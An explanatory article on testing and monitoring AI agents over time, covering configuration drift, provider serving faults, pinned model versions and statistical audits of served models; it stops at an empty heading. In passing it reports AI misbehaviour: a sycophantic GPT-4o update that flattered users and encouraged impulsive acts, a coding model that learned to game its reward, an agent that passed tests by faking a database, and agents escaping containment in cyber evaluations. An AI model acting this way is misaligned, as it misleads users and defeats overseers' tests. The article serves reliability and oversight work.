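# Behavioural regression testing and runtime observability for AI agents

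## What a single evaluation measures and what it leaves out

Behavioural regression testing and runtime observability are two ways to check AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, together with the prompt, tools and control code around it. Regression testing means rerunning the same tests whenever something in the agent changes, to catch regressions, which are changes after which the agent does worse on something it used to do acceptably. The tests are behavioural when they check the agent's actions and their effects as well as its final answer. Observability is how fully engineers can reconstruct a system's behaviour from the records it produces. Runtime observability is observability of an agent at work with real users.

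Developers usually test an agent once before release, on a fixed set of tasks, and treat the score as valid afterwards. This point-in-time evaluation suits a system that stays the same and always returns the same output for the same input, but agents often change and often return different outputs for the same input. Behavioural regression testing and runtime observability are both responses to this problem.

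### An agent that issues refunds

Customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5% of answers, in *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. As an example, an imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop pays refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff must approve any above $200.

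A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, which returns a delivery date and a price of $80. The agent then reads the refund policy, calls the payment tool and tells the customer that the money is on its way. This ordered sequence of model calls, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory. Its stored record is called a trace and consists of timed steps called spans.

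Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. Suppose the agent pays without checking the policy. The customer gets the same reply and the same $80, and the payment happens to be within the rules. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) warns against scoring only the final output in such cases, because the same flawed route can fail the next time the agent takes it.

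The agent's reply can also be wrong about what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its run that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the payment system has a record of one $80 refund to the right customer.

The harness is the software around the model. It consists of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the memory handling and the loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model. The configuration is everything that determines how the agent behaves, including the harness, the model's weights, the software that serves the model, the settings, the tools, the memory and the data sources. It also includes the text of the shop's refund policy, which a colleague in another department may edit without considering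 the agent.

### Where the two practices come from

Regression testing is an old practice in software engineering. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing one defect often introduces another, so programmers should in principle rerun all their earlier tests after each fix. Many teams now have a server run the tests whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration (CI).

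The term "observability" comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a period of time. For a linear system, engineers can calculate from its equations whether it is observable. Software engineers later used the term more loosely for services spread over many machines, where one user's click may set off work in dozens of programs. In 2010, Google's engineers described Dapper, a system that followed a request from program to program and stored its path as a tree of timed spans, the same form that agent traces take.

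Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, trace how people have run computer systems, from servers to cloud applications, machine-learning systems and now agents. They argue that the older tools work poorly for agents. A program that crashes usually logs an error, but an agent that refunds the wrong order may finish every step without logging one. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish completing a task from succeeding at it.

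In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a behavioural testing method for language models that replaced a single accuracy score with many small tests, each aimed at one ability, such as handling negation. Some tests had a known right answer. Others altered the input in a way that should not change the output, such as swapping one person's name for another, or in a way that should change it in a known direction. The models they tested only processed text, so there were no actions to check. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* draws a similar contrast for coding agents. It says most teams grade an agent like a student in an exam and cannot tell which behaviour went wrong when the score drops. It compares behavioural evaluations to integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together.

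### Four gaps

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent once on 200 made-up requests, and the agent handles 188 of them correctly, or 94%. The argument against relying on this score is that it describes only one run of each request, under one set of conditions, with one configuration, at one moment.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle the same request differently each time. Huo and colleagues compare the result to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass in one run and fail in the next though nobody has changed anything. This randomness adds little uncertainty to the overall score, since the standard error of the 94% is the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 / 200, or about 1.7 percentage points. It matters much more for individual requests, because one successful run cannot distinguish an agent that always gets the request right from one that does so three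 times in five.

The calculation also assumes that the 200 requests resemble a random sample of what customers send, which they may not. *Production is the New Prototype*, the consultancy 8th Light's notes on a 2026 conference, reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft tested an agent on simulated users and then saw it perform poorly in production. The simulated users had been too polite, patient and detailed, whereas real riders answered in one or two words. Lyft's team then trained a model on real users' words and defined characters for it to play, such as a "Refund Seeker". This made the test harder and brought its results closer to those in production.

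Test conditions can also hide a failure. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests, even though it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program calculated each answer on request. Stoica and colleagues point out that the test conditions differed from real use and, separately, that nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever users put into it. More realistic test data would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing. The refund shop has the same weakness if it never wrote down that the agent must not pay the same claim twice.

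A score also applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. It says engineers should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, part of a course for software teams, recommends collecting 20 to 50 real tasks and running them on a schedule and whenever the files that steer the agent change.

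Such changes are frequent. The technology news site VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. Some of that time may have gone into improvements, so these figures don't prove that the agents got worse. But they fit the interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which people described how prompts, control code and even evaluations become fitted to one model's behaviour, so that a newer model can break them. One team kept old models running beside the new ones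 for that reason. The other software behind agents changes too. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a survey by a company that sells tools for checking AI output, 70% of regulated enterprises updated the software and models behind their agents at least every three months, against 41% of unregulated ones.

An evaluation result can go out of date even when the shop changes nothing. In January, customers start returning presents that somebody else bought. A courier changes the format of its delivery dates. The model's provider may change what it serves under the same name, as has happened before. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, notes in its *State of AI Engineering* that changes to a model, a prompt or document retrieval can shift failure rates with no obvious change in code. An engineer who watches only the code would see no reason to test again. Pan, Hong and Xie define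 reliability over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and they treat the evidence as valid only while those conditions stay materially the same.

Closing one of the four gaps leaves the others open. Running every request ten times shows how consistent the agent is, but the simulated customers are still as polite as before. Rerunning a regression suite after each configuration change provides up-to-date evidence, but the tasks are the same, so anything unrealistic about them remains. Traces from live use show how the agent currently handles real customers, but they don't include correct answers to check against, and the agent has already issued the refund by the time anyone reads them.

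### What one evaluation still does well

A single test can still help the shop choose between two models if it gives both the same 200 requests in the same week. Polite test customers raise both models' scores, so the comparison can be sound even if the 94% is too high. It can still be unfair if the shop wrote its prompts around one of the two models. The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed chose their models in roughly this way, by trying the most powerful ones available and keeping whichever did best on their own task.

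A single evaluation can also find dangerous capabilities before release. One success is enough to establish that an agent can break into a computer system, whereas the shop needs many runs to claim that its agent reliably follows the refund policy. Pan, Hong and Xie point to cyber evaluations in which agents defeated their containment or reached real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or off. Live traces would record such an ability only after somebody had used it, and a developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back. A failed break-in is weaker evidence that the agent lacks the ability, because it may not have had the right tools or enough attempts.

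### What practitioners report

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the results of VentureBeat's own VB Pulse survey of 157 enterprises, conducted in June 2026. Half said they had, within the past year, released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure that reached customers, and a quarter had seen this more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that evaluations match real-world outcomes poorly.

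Later survey waves gave different figures for the share of respondents who test but still saw failures slip past. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 61% for August, counting only those of the 140 respondents whose organisations test before release. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports 42% for October, with about half of these failures reaching customers. It also gives a range of roughly 42% to 52% across the surveys, which does not include the August figure. Because the question covered the previous twelve months, practice cannot have improved that much between August and October. The spread probably reflects differences in who answered and what they counted.

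The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and VentureBeat has an interest in the subject because it also runs a conference, VB Transform. The question also doesn't distinguish a company with one bad release in a hundred from a company with fifty, so the surveys give no rate of failure per release. They do support the conclusion that passing and then failing is a common experience among firms that test. They can't show which of the four gaps was responsible, because no one asked respondents why the test had missed the fault.

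LangChain's survey measured how many teams record their agents' runs and how many test them. Of the 1,340 responses collected between 18 November and 2 December 2025, 89% reported "some form of observability", 52.4% reported running evaluations on test sets before release, and 37.3% reported evaluating agents in live use. LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for both recording and testing, so it benefits if readers feel behind on either. The sample leans towards small technology firms, with 63% of respondents working in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 people. The gap between recording and testing also depends on counting any form of observability. Only 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls, about ten points more than the share that ran evaluations on test sets before release.

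Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, most of them at universities, found even less formal testing when they surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outcomes) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Only 31 survey respondents answered the question on methods, and 74% of them had people check the agent's work. The interviews suggest that teams work this way because some agents' mistakes take a long time to surface. A coding agent's work can be checked by compiling it and running tests, but a mistake by an agent that handles insurance claims may only show up months later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

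Even teams that both record traces and run tests tend to keep the two apart. Huo and colleagues observe that traces usually sit in an observability product separate from the test suite. A developer who spots a skipped policy check while reading a trace will fix it, but will rarely write a test to catch it next time.

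## Why an agent has no single version

Two copies of an ordinary program with the same version number contain the same code. The nearest thing an agent has to a version number is the name of its model, which the harness sends with every request. That name covers at most the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. At least nine layers shape what the refund agent does, if the shop rents its model from a provider:

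| Layer | Who can change it | Does the model's name change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider | Yes for a pinned snapshot, no for an alias |
| Numerical precision and compiler | The provider | No |
| Hardware and routing | The provider or a cloud platform | No |
| Sampling settings | The shop where the provider allows it, otherwise the provider | No |
| Reasoning effort | The shop, but the provider sets the default | No |
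| System prompt | The shop, or the maker of a ready-made agent | No |
| Harness code | The shop, or the maker of a ready-made harness | No |
| Tools and their data | The shop's staff and outside companies | No |
| Stored memory | The agent and its users | No |

### The model and the machines that run it

A pinned snapshot is a model name, often with a date in it, that the provider commits to keeping on the same weights. An alias points to whichever snapshot the provider chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias gpt-realtime-mini moved from an October snapshot to a December one on 13 January 2026. The form of a name does not always show whether it is an alias or a pinned snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a pinned snapshot.

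The same weights can produce different text on different machines. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. Even under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the output can vary because computers round the scores. Two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, round them differently. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and everything after that point may differ.

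In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in both formats on identical hardware and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts. Many of the differences were harmless. When one of the models wrote short programs, only 26.2% of its outputs matched token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result when run. On school mathematics problems, though, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong. Switches in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the overall score almost the same. These models were much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the percentages may not apply to those agents.

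Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). For one reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared, but 32-bit arithmetic takes more computing resources.

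Serving software can do far more damage than rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, a model with public weights, on the open-source serving program vLLM. On a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls on the service run by its developer, Moonshot AI, and 218 on vLLM. The main cause was the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text format the model learned in training. vLLM discarded one of the template's settings, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. After repairs to the template, vLLM's count rose to about 1,000. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts, and the company now publishes tests that hosts can run.

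Providers have been taking control of sampling settings from developers. These settings, such as temperature, determine how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperature values. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026. Developers who used to set temperature to zero to make their tests more repeatable can no longer do so on these models.

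Developers can still set reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, but if they leave it out, they get the provider's default. OpenAI set that default to medium for GPT-5, to none for GPT-5.1 and to medium again for GPT-5.5.

### The software around the model

Makers of popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day, and most of the changes are to prompts, tools and context handling, according to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). The harness can affect a model's performance considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

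*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), whose setting is closer to the refund agent's, tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to find the policy through a search tool. A DeepSeek model showed no significant difference between harnesses. The evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model was suggestive (p = 0.07).

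*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. But the calculation gives each harness a single average effect for all models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another looks neutral. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found such reversals. For a team that uses one model with one harness, an average over other pairings is a poor guide to how its own pairing behaves.

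Tools can change even during a run. Since 30 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace an agent's tools mid-session, so one trajectory can span two configurations. Stored memory also varies between customers at the same moment. If the refund agent keeps notes on earlier conversations, a customer with five past complaints gets a different configuration from a new customer.

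### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude got worse answers from models whose names had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind of chip needs its own software.

On 5 August, a routing fault began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. When a user's request went to a wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On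 Amazon's cloud platform the share peaked at 0.18%, so the risk for customers using the same model depended on where they bought it.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

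The compiler fault's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround. The compiler was converting some 16-bit calculations to 32-bit ones for speed, so parts of the system ranked different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely wrong ones, but only at some batch sizes and with some model configurations. This fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

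Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A routing fault this small is hard to detect from a benchmark score. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with one request each, a 0.8% fault would misroute four requests, and failing all four tasks would lower the score by less than one percentage point. The fault would not affect the score at all if the benchmark's requests bypassed the faulty router.

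The postmortem does not discuss code review, but reviewers would have had little chance of spotting the compiler fault, which lay outside the code the engineers had rewritten. Internal use was also a weak check, since many users saw nothing wrong while others had repeated trouble. Users on different platforms reported different symptoms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the load-balancing change.

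Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and building better tools for investigating user reports.

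### Anthropic's Claude Code changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three changes to the software around the model, made in March and April 2026, worsened its coding agent. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, but not the API. An agent built on the SDK could therefore have got worse while one that called the API from its own harness did not, even though both used the same model name.

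On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

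The caching fault began on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, engineers wrote code to clear this reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but the code went on clearing it at every later turn. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

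This fault got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

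On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, unless the task needed more, final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression because the tests were too narrow. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the limit on 20 April.

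Since then, Anthropic has required a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version, that its automated reviewer would get more of the surrounding code, and that changes that might reduce intelligence would have a longer trial and a gradual release.

### New weights under an old name

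In April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT but kept the product's name. It had already released five major updates to the model since launching it in May 2024, each with new training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it released another update on 24 and 25 April and then withdrew it. The new model was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

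The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor measure of it because sycophantic answers are meant to please them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Users of "GPT-4o" therefore got at least three configurations within five days. OpenAI has since said it will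 treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, test for sycophancy and announce even small updates.

### What pinning fixes and leaves open

A developer who calls a pinned snapshot avoids this kind of surprise, because the provider must publish new weights under a new name. The shop can then test the new model before switching. If the agent gets worse while the name stays the same, the shop can largely rule out the weights as the cause.

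The serving systems can still change. Anthropic states that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed model name, and that such an update is the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding fault in both models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A shop that had run tests with photographs of broken headphones in those three days would probably have got a score that was too low. The shop's own prompt, tools and policy text can also change while the model is pinned.

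Pinned snapshots also expire. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but lists only three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Platforms that resell a model may drop it before its developer does. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 for removal from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September 2026, while Anthropic says it will retire the model no earlier than 5 February 2027.

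Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, which stops the agent but alerts the shop. From 8 October 2026, Google instead automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released on 13 August, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A refund agent set to use Gemini 3.7 Flash would have kept issuing refunds with a model the shop might never have tested.

A team can avoid model retirement dates by downloading public weights and running them itself. It then has to maintain the serving software, which carries the risks seen in the Kimi K2 case.

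### Agents that learn in use

Some companies update a model's weights using data from its work with users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the code-editor company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the model's work, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs evaluations. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The cycle takes about five hours. For its code-completion model, Tab, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step.

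Each Composer checkpoint is fixed, so Cursor can test it, but an outside company that spends a day testing Composer may finish after Cursor has replaced the checkpoint. Learning from users also creates new faults. Cursor's training process at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor found the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

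In full continual learning, a model's weights would change during use, with no pause for testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluators would then no longer have the fixed model their tests depend on. For example, if users often object to refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. According to the post, this kind of learning is still some way off for the most advanced models.

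The post's distinction between memory and weights matters for repair because an engineer can delete a harmful note from the refund agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. An engineer can copy either one and test the copy, but the result describes only the state at the time of copying, and the live agent keeps changing. If engineers test the live agent continuously instead, the model may learn from the tests. The post suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and logging what it learns, but it describes none of these remedies as fully developed.

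### A manifest in place of a version number

Since no single number identifies a configuration, developers can store a manifest with each run, meaning a list of every layer as it stood at the time. The newsletter tairc, in *Version Drift*, proposes a similar "evaluation identity record", which also covers the test data and the scoring method, because a changed test can move a score while the agent stays the same. For one test of the refund agent, the manifest might look like this:

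```yaml
run:
  id: refund-test-0412
  started: 2026-12-03T14:07:22Z
model:
  requested: example-model-2026-09-15   # pinned snapshot
  returned: example-model-2026-09-15
  retirement: not before 2027-09-15
serving:
  platform: provider API, EU region
  api_version: 2026-10-21
  precision_and_compiler: not disclosed
  hardware_and_routing: not disclosed
sampling: provider default, not adjustable
reasoning_effort: high                  # set explicitly
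system_prompt: sha256 3f9a...c1
harness:
  commit: 8c21e07
  feature_flags: [short_replies_off]
tools:
  definitions: sha256 77b0...4e
  order_lookup: 2.3
  payment: 1.8 (test mode)
data:
  refund_policy: revision 14
memory: empty at start
test:
  suite: refunds, revision 31
  scoring: revision 6
```

The sha256 entries are hashes, short fingerprints that change if a single character of the text changes. The commit identifies a saved state of the harness code. Both let an engineer check whether two runs used the same files, provided the team also keeps the files. The manifest lists the model requested and the model returned separately because a provider may redirect a request, although not every provider reports the model it used.

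Records of this kind helped OpenAI when users complained in autumn 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team extended its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the session. They found no single large cause. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a sampling fault that made answers switch language had affected under 0.25% of sessions. The team also compared months of requests and found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, which made no difference. It removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn pieces of code on or off, so that there were fewer combinations to investigate.

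OpenAI's engineers could look up the hardware because they ran it. The shop has to write "not disclosed", so two of its runs can have identical manifests and still differ in the layers it cannot see. Recording the start time partly makes up for this. If the provider later publishes the dates of a fault, as Anthropic did for August and September 2025, the shop can find the runs from those dates and retest those cases.

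## Detecting that a served model has changed

A team that uses a model through a provider's API cannot see several layers of the configuration, but it can test whether they have changed by sending the same requests to the same endpoint on two dates and comparing the answers. A model can answer the same request in different ways, so a single different answer is weak evidence of a change, and the team needs a statistical test.

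An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model. Let P be the probability distribution of the endpoint's answers when the shop ran its evaluation, and Q the distribution today. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same. The shop computes a number that grows as its samples from P and Q become less alike, and rejects the null hypothesis if a number that large would be unlikely when P and Q are the same. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change.

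A permutation test shows how large a difference chance can produce. An engineer pools the old and new answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the difference between the groups, perhaps 1,000 times. If the model is the same, the dates are arbitrary labels, so the difference between the old and new answers should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

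Researchers often reject the null hypothesis when p is below 5%, but that threshold is too lax for continuous monitoring. A team that tested every hour would run 8,760 tests a year and could expect about 438 false alarms even if the model never changed.

An auditor can also get P by running a model's published weights on trusted machines. The test then checks whether a provider serves the model it advertises.

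### An early comparison of ChatGPT versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known result, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got much worse.

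Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed this reading in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. The model's behaviour had changed, but they found no evidence that it had lost a capability. A change in behaviour can still harm an agent whose prompts were written for the old version.

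The study compared two versions that were openly different, so it did not have to detect a hidden change. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) also doubted that GPT-4 had declined. He thought the lack of release notes might matter more, because developers cannot build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

### Comparing samples of text

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the problem as a test of whether the served model's outputs follow the same distribution as a reference model's. In their main experiments, they had both models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, about ten times per passage, for up to 50 tokens each time.

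To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. Their test number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this count:

MMD = (average match within P) + (average match within Q) − 2 × (average match between P and Q)

Suppose two old answers match in 12 positions on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old and a new answer match in 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, an old and a new answer would also match in about 12 positions on average, and the MMD would be about zero.

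In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized (stored with fewer bits per number) or watermarked. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected almost every swap of one model for another, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints failed. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider learned of the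 work before publication.

An auditor who has the model's weights can make fewer paid requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer per prompt from the provider with many from a local copy. Each answer is scored by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, and the test finds where the provider's score falls among the local scores. If the models are the same, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such comparisons of distributions from a stricter check, in which the auditor compares outputs produced with the same random seed. A customer using a closed model has neither the weights nor the seed, but can still compare new answers with old ones.

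### Substituted models and hidden prompts

Some companies resell access to other developers' models and may substitute cheaper ones. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of such resellers in which 11 of 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed an identity check. One served GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, in place of GPT-5.

Tests that compare text can also produce false positives when an honest reseller has not changed the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and added each of three system prompts in turn, the shortest of which was a single space. Across the 15 combinations, Gao and colleagues' test produced ten false positives and Zhu and colleagues' test produced eight.

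AgentProv instead compares which tool a model picks when several do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event. With 20 such tasks and 50 tries at each, it told apart all 630 pairs of models in its main test and raised one false alarm in the 15 combinations with added prompts. On nine live endpoints, it accepted seven while Gao and colleagues' test accepted one, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

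For an auditor who suspects a swapped model, an alarm caused by a hidden system prompt is a false alarm. But the refund shop may need a test that detects a provider's new system prompt, because the prompt could change how the agent treats customers.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Repeated tests with long answers are expensive. The DailyBench project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that needs only one token of output.

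Some providers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest next tokens, usually for the top 5 to 20. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token, but they fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so an engineer cannot simply check whether they are equal. The method works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities. Repeat this several times on each date.
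2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list.
3. Average each token's log-probability for each date.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to find how often chance gives a result at least as large.

For example, suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last month and have −0.52, −1.10 and −3.15 today. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.09. That could be a clear change if the endpoint is usually steady, or ordinary noise if it isn't.

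A meaningless prompt works because most changes to a model, such as further training, affect all its weights and therefore shift its probabilities even on unrelated text. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them.

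### Border inputs

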